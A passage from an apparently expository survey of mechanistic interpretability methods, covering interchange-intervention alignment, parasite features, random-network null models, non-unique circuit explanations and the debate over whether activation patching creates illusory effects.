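Although such maps provably exist, training might not find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of three kinds. The simplest used whole neurons, the second used rotations, and the third used a reversible neural network, which can bend activation space in ways that a rotation cannot. They began with hierarchical equality. They made each x a list of four numbers and trained a small network with three layers of 16 neurons to over 99% accuracy.

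The apparent location of E₁ and E₂ depended on which maps the team allowed. With rotations, the algorithm that computes both equalities matched the first two layers well and the third much less well, which might suggest that the network has finished using E₁ and E₂ by the third layer. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where in a network each variable is.

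The team then tried a network that still had its random starting weights. Such a network cannot do the task, but the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%. But a third algorithm, which copies x₁ and then computes the answer in one step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even on the trained network. Further tests suggested that the layers preserved x₁ but the map was too small to use it. The maps researchers can train are therefore less powerful than the one in the proof.

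For language models, the team used indirect object identification and Pythia, a family of models released with saved copies from throughout training. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names, including the answer, come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the answer is the first name, Juana. If the variable were set to ABAB, the answer would be Kristi. Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but the non-linear map still aligned the algorithm with the 31-million and 70-million models. With random weights, alignment reached 100% for all four sizes. For the two small models, it was slightly lower after training than before, possibly because their activations had become so similar that the map had more difficulty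 telling them apart.

Copies of the largest model saved during training show how the result depends on the map. The model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training started. A map with four layers did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, and maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

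The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not predict the results for random networks. Those results are possible because a swap never tests whether the network can find the answer from the sentence. The map receives activations that identify both sentences, and it can return whatever activations produce the desired name. Sutter and colleagues note that even the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the rotations may also have learned part of the task.

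### What a contrived map cannot predict

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because building it takes complete knowledge of the network and of every input. The proof does not show that such a map could be learned from limited data, or that a learned one would work on new inputs. The maps the team trained did work on new sentences of the same kind, but IIA was low when they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. A test set from the same source as the training data did not expose this problem. Similarly, Akaike's correction cannot show how a spring behaves under much heavier weights.

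Geiger, Harding and Icard build their reply on this point. They accept that, with unlimited maps, every suitable network implements every suitable algorithm, in the minimal sense that someone who knew the map could use the algorithm's variables to control the network. But they argue that not all such implementations are explanatory. For example, a circuit might compute E₁ from the first pair and compute the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, without comparing the second pair separately. E₂ is true exactly when E₁ and the final answer agree, so we can relabel the circuit's states to include E₂ and say that it runs the three-step algorithm. The relabelling is consistent, but the matching interventions are odd. To make E₁ false without changing E₂, an experimenter has to replace the one-step computation with a different function.

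The relabelling also yields no new predictions. Suppose a child has learned the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should still succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. A failure would count against the hypothesis, or at least restrict it to faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that an algorithm explains a network's success when the network can apply the same steps to an open-ended range of new inputs. They expect that to happen only if the map follows distinctions that the network itself uses.

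### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to go back to linear maps, such as rotations. A linear map is uniform in something like Chalmers's sense, because it applies the same fixed weightings to every set of activations and so cannot treat (12, 5) as a special case. Linear maps also suit networks, since each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily read a variable that lies along a direction.

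Hypotheses can fail a test that is restricted to rotations. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carried digit in four-digit addition, using a form of DAS that learns a rotation and how many coordinates to swap. Each swap should have changed exactly one digit of the answer, but on held-out problems it did so 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another.

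Linear hypotheses are easy to test, but that is no reason to think that networks store everything linearly. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can learn to store symbols by the size of their activations as well as by direction. Researchers disagree about whether large language models do anything comparable. Sutter and colleagues cite a finding that models arrange the days of the week in a circle as an example of non-linear storage. Geiger, Harding and Icard count the same finding as linear but multi-dimensional, and say that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained language model. If such variables exist, a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss them, but allowing any map lets the researcher find whatever algorithm they look for. Faced with this dilemma, which gives their paper its title, Sutter and colleagues lean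 towards the linear view because the rotations improved as the model learned, but they admit that they cannot turn that intuition into an argument.

Linear maps can also find variables that play no part in the computation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Suppose one neuron, g, is −1 after "the man" and 1 after "the woman", and nothing later in the network depends on it. The network continues with "are" if another neuron, n, is positive and "is" if n is negative. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both.

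Now suppose we describe the two neurons with the coordinates c = g and e = n − g. This linear map is reversible, since g = c and n = e + c. For "the man", c is −1 and e is 0. If we copy c = 1 from "the woman" and reverse the map, n becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and the network continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, but only because the map connects a neuron the network doesn't use to one it does.

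Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a reversible linear map can produce such a feature whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and a different direction steers the output, and they prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they made gender control the verb by following a rotation with an arbitrary reversible linear map on only two coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect but did not consistently make gender control the verb.

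The same kind of map also located the carried 1 in Llama 3.1's two-digit addition, where Mueller and colleagues had had limited success. IIA supported this finding, but when the team removed both coordinates from the layer, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally. This is not conclusive, because models can compensate for missing parts. A more serious problem is that the method could also make a swapped carry change the sum by amounts other than ten. Its success with ten is therefore poor evidence that the model carries.

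The team also found a way to recognise parasite features. They moved activations to many points on the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the output at each. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasites, the direction that separated the sentences was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

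Tighter limits on the map help only to a degree. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using linear maps that cannot amplify activations. This rule would exclude the map from g to n, which amplifies some activations. But it would still allow rotations, which amplify nothing, and the second theorem covers rotations. Restricting the map makes false alignments harder to find, but a researcher who finds an alignment still has to ask how well the same method would score where the proposed mechanism is absent.

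### Random networks as a control

A null model is a comparison network that lacks the mechanism a researcher is looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the brain that appeared to respond, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of comparisons.

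The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The team ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and averaged the activations over each sentence. They searched every layer for patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive, and found some that passed the usual 5% significance threshold. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, and it predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training set better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. The paper says the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network.

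A random network can score well because random weights scramble information without destroying it. Suppose a neuron with random weights computes 0.3A + 0.7B. On the inputs 00, 10, 01 and 11 it gives four different values, 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. A rule that answers "true" between 0.15 and 0.85 then computes XOR, although the network has learned nothing. In the same way, "wonderful" and "dreadful" produce different activations in a random BERT, and a probe with enough examples can learn which activations go with good reviews, even though the network has only passed on the difference between the words.

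Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders share this problem with probes and alignment maps. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Julius Adebayo and others showed in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible after someone randomises the network's weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into a large number of features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each will correspond to a concept. In 2025 Thomas Heap and others found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. The text itself has structure, so a feature that responds only to certain words need not reflect anything the transformer has learned.

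Another kind of control keeps the trained network and randomises the task. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed these control tasks for probes in 2019. For example, a probe for parts of speech learns to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In the control task, each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on arbitrary labels, the first score is weak evidence that the network represents grammar. If the second score is 60% instead, memorising is a much less likely explanation for the first. Aryaman Arora and others have since applied control tasks to interchange interventions. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be, despite other proposals such as measuring its description length, and that the same disagreement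 has now arisen over alignment maps.

### Choosing a null model and interpreting the result

A good null model preserves everything that could produce the score except the mechanism in question. Which one to use depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several that are easy to make, and the table adds the control task.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a higher score on the real case suggests |
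|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture, inputs and method of analysis | The result depends on training |
| One block of layers reset to random weights | Whatever the other layers learned | The result depends on what that block learned |
| Copy saved before the model could do the task | Architecture and early training | The result goes with the ability |
| Randomly rotated activations | All the information in the layer | The result depends on particular neurons |
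| Arbitrary labels | The trained network | The result is more than memorising |

Some of these comparisons are useless for some methods. For example, a linear probe can undo a rotation, so it should do equally well on rotated activations whether or not its result is real. The researcher also has to repeat the whole analysis on the null model, including training a new map and searching for the best layer. Otherwise, only the real network can benefit from a lucky search.

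By this standard, the eight-layer map's near-perfect score on the trained Pythia model is no evidence that the model learned the ABAB–ABBA algorithm, because a perfect score was also possible with random weights. The rotations, by contrast, scored well only after the model had learned the task, which suggests that they depend on something it acquired in training. For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* finds that a formal comparison with randomised networks removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller.

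A wrong hypothesis can still beat a random network, because training changes a network in many ways and a map may exploit any of them. The hypothesis of a carried one in Llama 3.1 relied on a direction that reliably changed the model's sums. A random network cannot add, so it would have no such direction. A correct hypothesis can also fail to beat a random network if it concerns information that the random network preserves equally well. For example, a model has to use the names to complete a sentence about Mary and John, but a probe could probably recover them from a random network's activations too. If a hypothesis fails to beat a random network, its score is not evidence for it, but it may still be true.

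The most demanding comparison is with a network that does the same task by a different method. For the claim that a network computes XOR as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), the network that subtracts its inputs is ideal, because it always gives the right output but its hidden layer cannot hold A OR B. A method that reports finding the formula there is too flexible. Building a language model that identifies indirect objects by a known, different method is much harder, so most published comparisons use random weights. These comparisons can show that training matters, but not which algorithm it produced.

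## Incompatible explanations that pass the same test

Several hypotheses can pass the same test, even one that a random network fails. A test is identifiable if only one explanation can pass it, not counting differences that everyone agrees to ignore. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters predict the same data.

A test cannot identify which of two hypotheses is correct when both predict the same results, as with the outputs of the two XOR networks. More trials of the same kind will not help. Noise is a different problem, because if the hypotheses predict even slightly different results, enough trials will separate them.

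In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum number of trials needed to establish a claim about a mechanism. Let D be the average evidence per trial against the nearest mechanism for which the claim is false, measured as a difference in log-likelihood. An experimenter who accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. If α is 5% and D is 0.1, that minimum is about 30 trials. If D is 0, no number of trials is enough. In one of their examples, a network with feedback between its units and a chain without feedback give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so D is 0 for anyone who sees only inputs and outputs. Recording a single internal unit, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

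### Searching a small network exhaustively

Researchers usually stop after finding one good explanation, so they do not learn how many others would have passed the same test. Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

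One of their searches starts with circuits and then looks for algorithms that could explain them. The team ran every possible circuit in their XOR network, which has two hidden layers, with the rest of the network deleted. They called a circuit perfect if it still gave the right output every time. They then interpreted each perfect circuit layer by layer, looking for cut-offs that split a neuron's activations into true and false values matching a logic gate applied to the neurons before it. When several gates fitted, the search followed each one. It found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

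The other search starts with an algorithm, written as a formula, and looks for where the network could implement it. It assigns the formula's intermediate steps to different groups of neurons and keeps the assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The team tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula.

When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The team expected networks trained to compute several logic gates at once to have fewer explanations, because a network with more to do should have less spare capacity. The number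 did fall, but it did not fall further beyond four gates.

Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but the team found a lower bound on the number of perfect circuits in a classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s. They split the classifier in two and searched only the last part, which had three neurons in each hidden layer. It contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Any working circuit in the first part can continue through any of these, so the whole classifier has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209.

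### Redescriptions and real rivals

These totals do not show how many of the explanations disagree about anything important. Small choices can produce a large total, since ten neurons with two possible readings each allow 1,024 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues published detailed results for another XOR network, which let us examine the disagreements themselves.

Four of the 56 formulas for XOR passed the intervention test on that network, and all four are variations on a single idea. One is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), or "at least one but not both". Another is NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)), or "neither both nor none", which means the same thing. The other two only add a redundant check of A OR B. None of the four uses A AND NOT B.

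The search from circuits gave 114,230 interpretations of this network, while the search from algorithms gave 12 mappings. One circuit had 24 interpretations. Half of them assign NOT (A AND B) to one neuron in the first hidden layer and NOT (A OR B) to a second, while the other half reverse the two. Both assignments fit because each neuron's activation falls as more inputs are 1, so a low cut-off separates 11 from the other inputs and a high cut-off separates 00 from the others. Interventions resolve this conflict. In all 12 mappings that passed, the same neuron carries A AND B, or its negation, and other neurons carry A OR B.

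Other interpretations of that circuit agree on every input. Let P be NOT (A AND B) and Q be NOT (A OR B). A neuron in the second hidden layer computes P OR Q under one interpretation and copies P under another. Q is never true unless P is, so P OR Q always equals P. Many of the extra interpretations of this network thus came from a search that never intervened on the activations, and from different wordings of the same steps. Some real uncertainty remained because two neurons were equally good candidates for A OR B.

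To count real rivals, we need a rule for when two explanations are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that they are equivalent if they fit exactly the same networks. By this rule, the two wordings of "at least one but not both" are equivalent. The explanation (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A) is a real rival because it does not fit the network that adds its inputs.

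The paper also describes how to check whether two networks share an interpretation without identifying it. The researcher makes variants of each network by altering components that do not affect the behaviour, then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score of 0 means they always do, and a score of 1 means there is no difference. The team tried this on transformers they had programmed to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sorted the numbers and two counted them. The sorting programs scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, and 0.01 when compared with the counting programs.

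On indirect object identification, the average score was at least 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. But models in a family also share training data and much of their design, so they could have similar activations without running the same algorithm. The method requires knowing which components do not affect the behaviour, which is already a claim about the circuit.

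### Different circuits in language models

In language models, non-uniqueness usually appears when repeated searches return different circuits for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. There are so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets must add up to nearly the same output, and a small difference in output does not change the model's preferred answer if that answer leads by a clear margin.

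*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a copying task to test whether such circuits compute different things. A model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and it should produce the sixth. The team varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated runs with equally common words. Connections that the search found for only one group of words also helped with the other groups. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the team applied the same procedure to small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and found that the rules used different components. The copying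 circuits therefore look like one mechanism plus some connections that the search could have kept or dropped.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings for circuit discovery, such as how to ablate components and how to measure success, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. The most common explanation, at 41%, was that the behaviour comes mainly from early layers, and the next most common, at 28%, was that it comes mainly from late layers. The circuits also tended to succeed on different sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

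This is weaker evidence for rival mechanisms than it seems. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right about half the time, so many of them did not explain the behaviour. Kappa was also close to zero for circuits that were right 95% of the time, but that only means their few errors fell on different sentences, which could happen with two damaged copies of the same mechanism. The disagreement about layers is harder to dismiss, because even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed about whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers.

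Sometimes many explanations pass the same test because of what the researcher asked. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models questions with an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* with the answer "Scar" and the intermediate answer "Simba". For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate one. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

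The neurons' effects were roughly additive, which may explain why separate pairs could each change the answer. If "Scar" leads by 2 logits and each of four neurons reduces that lead by 1.5, any two of them are enough. The pairs would then be parts of one distributed effect rather than rival mechanisms.

### Questions, candidates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes all these tests in the same terms. A researcher chooses a distribution of questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The questions may concern ordinary runs ("what is the output on this input?") or interventions ("what would it be if this activation were 1?"). The score of an explanation e is its average error:

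L(e) = average over questions q of error(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), for example, is 1 − L when the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest L.

These terms make the paper's four kinds of failure more precise. With estimation error, a different sample of questions or inputs would have led to a different explanation. With misspecification, even the best admissible explanation has a high L, as when someone looks for XOR in the network that adds its inputs but allows only explanations that apply one cut-off to one neuron. With non-identifiability, several incompatible explanations share the lowest L, so the researcher needs different questions or a different class of explanations. With a mismatch, the questions do not test the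 claim, as when a researcher takes a probe's success as proof that the network uses a concept.

Whether to admit fewer explanations or ask more questions depends on why incompatible explanations pass the same test. Probes and sparse autoencoders suffer mainly from underspecification, where many flexible models fit the same observations. Admitting fewer explanations helps here, for instance by limiting how complex a probe can be. Ablation and circuit discovery suffer mainly from overdetermination, where the network has several pathways and each is sufficient by itself. This calls for more questions, especially about targeted interventions.

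The paper illustrates overdetermination with a tiny network. Components A and B both copy the input X, and the output is A OR B. A circuit that omits a component treats it as always 0.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

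The first two columns do not distinguish the three circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help either, because A and B play identical roles. The two interventions rule out the single-component circuits, leaving only the circuit that contains both A and B.

Richer questions can also have unique answers in language models. He and colleagues swapped the activations of attention heads between prompts in five models with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, again on indirect object identification. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough to carry the answer from one prompt to the other. The result depends on the success threshold, and at 95% some of the models needed three heads.

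Asking fewer questions, by contrast, can never shrink the set of exact explanations. An exact explanation is correct on every question, so it remains exact if the researcher drops some of them. Any explanation that failed only on the dropped questions becomes exact too. In the table, dropping the last column would return the circuit with only A to the set.

This argument assumes that an exact explanation exists. Suppose instead that two candidate explanations each get one question wrong, but not the same one. Dropping either question leaves only one candidate with a perfect score. A researcher could therefore produce a unique winner just by choosing the questions, so readers need to know which questions the researcher asked.

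### Whether uniqueness matters

Realists, such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi, think that a network runs a particular algorithm and that an explanation should identify it. If several incompatible explanations get perfect scores on the same test, a realist must conclude that the test cannot single out the true one.

Pragmatists want explanations that support prediction and control. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) relates this attitude to constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory must predict what we can observe but need not describe hidden reality. Someone who holds this view can use sparse autoencoder features to control a model without claiming that they are the model's own concepts. Méloux and colleagues cite a precedent in classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities yet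 make identical predictions.

The precedent is reassuring only when rival explanations predict the same results for everything a researcher might want to do. Rival explanations of a network may match only on the questions researchers have asked so far. In the network with two pathways, someone who accepts the circuit containing only A might disable A to stop the behaviour, and would then find that it continues through B. The two positions differ only on rivals that no available experiment could distinguish.

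*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sides with the pragmatists and recommends reporting every explanation that survives. If researchers had tested the two-pathway network only on its outputs, they should report that either pathway is sufficient and that all three circuits fit the evidence. Nobody could use a list of 45,500 interpretations, but a researcher can report what the surviving interpretations have in common, such as their reliance on A AND B and A OR B. Makou and colleagues similarly suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Such summaries can mislead, because the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B share no components, although the behaviour depends on both.

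### Stating the assumptions

A researcher who names one mechanism when several would pass the test is relying on assumptions that rule out the others. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should state these assumptions whenever they make causal claims. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification", meaning that a high score shows what changed when someone intervened, but not that the proposed mechanism is the reason. For the indirect object circuit, they list the assumptions that the circuit includes every pathway for the behaviour, that patching does not activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

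Lin and Liu want researchers to state in each paper whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions, and explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed. Each core assumption should come with a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what would count against it. They accept that some researchers see interpretability as engineering, but reply that these researchers can avoid causal language.

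Lin and Liu examined ten papers on four kinds of method to show that the practice is missing. None had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them, and eight used a validation score as a full or partial substitute. A second audit of 30 papers adds little because its coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure.

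An explicit assumption may be false, but critics can test it. To test the assumption about parallel pathways, for example, they could look for a patch that changes the output through a component that normally has no effect on it. Lin and Liu acknowledge, however, that the lists of assumptions could become boilerplate.

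## Patching effects that the network does not produce by itself

A lot of causal evidence about networks depends on Lin and Liu's assumption that patching does not activate parallel pathways. A probe can find information that a network ignores, and patching seemed to solve this problem. If copying an activation from one run into another changes the answer as predicted, the later layers must respond to that activation, which correlation could not show.

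A patching experiment shows how later layers respond to the patched activation, but not whether the network ever produces that activation by itself. When a researcher copies a component's whole activation, the component took that value on at least one input. But copying only the part along one or a few directions mixes two activations, and the component might not produce that mixture on any input.

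Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that repeatedly patching coordinates eventually produces activations outside the normal region for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three popular methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS), move the activations of real networks away from their normal distribution. This does not make the results of those methods wrong, but it makes it unclear what produced them.

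### A patch that builds its own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a patch can create an effect. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)
output = 2h₂ + h₃

The unit h₁ is disconnected, since the output does not depend on it. Unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but never does, because it is 0 on every input. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

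Suppose a researcher proposes that the network stores x along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, and tests this by patching from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1. The activations (5, 0, 5) have a component of 5/√2 along this direction, and (1, 0, 1) have a component of 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0). The output becomes 5, as the hypothesis predicts.

| Direction patched | Activations afterwards | Output |
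|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. The patch works because the diagonal direction combines h₁, which differs between the two inputs, with h₂, which can change the output. The patch uses the difference in h₁, which normally doesn't affect the output, to change h₂, which is normally silent. Parasite features arise in a similar way.

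### A direction between two groups of heads

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. According to Wang and colleagues, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that information to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups and seemed to contribute very little.

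The team used DAS to train a single direction in that MLP's hidden activations, so that patching along it from a sentence with the names in one order into a sentence with the opposite order would make the model prefer the wrong name. They then trained a direction in the residual stream just after layer 8, and tested both directions on sentences with new names, places, objects and wording. They measured the percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong one.

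| What the patch copied | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching along one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected, meaning that changes in them don't affect what the MLP adds.

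A researcher can check for this by splitting the learned direction into a part that cannot affect the layer's output and a remainder, then patching along the remainder alone. In the MLP, this removed most of the patching effect. The researcher can also check how normal activations vary along each part. The order of the names showed up much more clearly along the part that cannot affect the output, as it would if the remainder were close to dormant.

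The team also gave the MLP random weights and searched for a direction in it, adding the change that each patch caused in the random MLP's output to the real layer's output. They found a direction with a larger effect than the original. Random weights contain no information about names, so the effect seems to come from the MLP's position between the two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect similar directions in almost any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

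The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. The team treated the part of it that the three main name-copying heads could not read as disconnected, and removing that part made little difference. The learned direction was also close to the one those heads' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Tracing it backwards, the team found that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it. They recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch.

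Dormant pathways might also explain why ROME can edit facts in layers that do not seem to store them, as Peter Hase and others found. ROME makes a language model state a new fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, by slightly changing the output weights of one MLP. Makelov and colleagues show that in many layers such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention fails without its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

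### Illusion or distributed representation

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these effects illusions. Several of them had helped develop DAS. They point out that networks often spread a variable over many neurons, and that earlier layers determine the directions in which normal activations vary. These can include directions that later layers ignore. A good representation may therefore have a disconnected part, and it is not spurious just because it loses some of its effect when that part is removed.

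They illustrate this with h₃, the unit that actually carries x in the small network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can. When they patch from x = 5 into x = 1 using only the second part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the check appears to reject the one direction that everybody accepts.

This figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as a patch along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But then the diagonal direction passes too, because its remainder also points along (0, 2, 1). So Wu and colleagues are right that the check cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network. The output is a single number, so only one direction is left after we remove everything disconnected. The MLP in GPT-2 small outputs 768 numbers,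 which makes the check more informative there.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the small network has more than one correct description. With the diagonal direction as one of the axes, the network computes x − x + x, and patching along the diagonal replaces one of the two positive copies of x. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the choice of axes is arbitrary in this example. In a real model, the corresponding claim is that the MLP contains two strong signals about name order that almost exactly cancel. Makelov and colleagues find it hard to believe that this happens in one MLP after another, particularly since random weights give the same result.

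This reflects a disagreement about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues judge a proposed algorithm by how well it lets researchers control the network through interventions. By this standard, someone who can make the network output any number by patching along the diagonal has learned something true about it. If researchers found well-supported cases in language models, Wu and colleagues would regard them as evidence of "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

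Wu and colleagues doubt that Makelov and colleagues have found such a case. Patching along the MLP direction made the model output the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate effects, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as removing about half of the difference although the model's behaviour hardly changes. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a direction in an MLP could replace one city with another, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this shows only that some direction can force a particular answer.

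This last objection is sound. The objection about the 4.2% is weaker, because the model normally gives the right name a much higher probability than the wrong one. The logit difference averaged about 3.3 on the test sentences, which makes the right name roughly 27 times as likely. Removing 46.7% of that difference would reduce the ratio to about 6, which is a large change for one component when four heads contribute to the signal.

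The two teams agree about the MLP. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, IIA was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. This leaves intact the central claim of Makelov and colleagues that a patch can push the output in the predicted direction from a place the network does not normally use for the task. Wu and colleagues have shown that a disconnected part does not prove that a direction is spurious, and that an effect may be useful for control whatever its origin. But usefulness for control does not support a hypothesis about how the network gets its answers on normal inputs. In the small network, h₂ is 0 on all normal inputs, so it cannot contribute to those answers.

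### Measuring how unnatural a patch is

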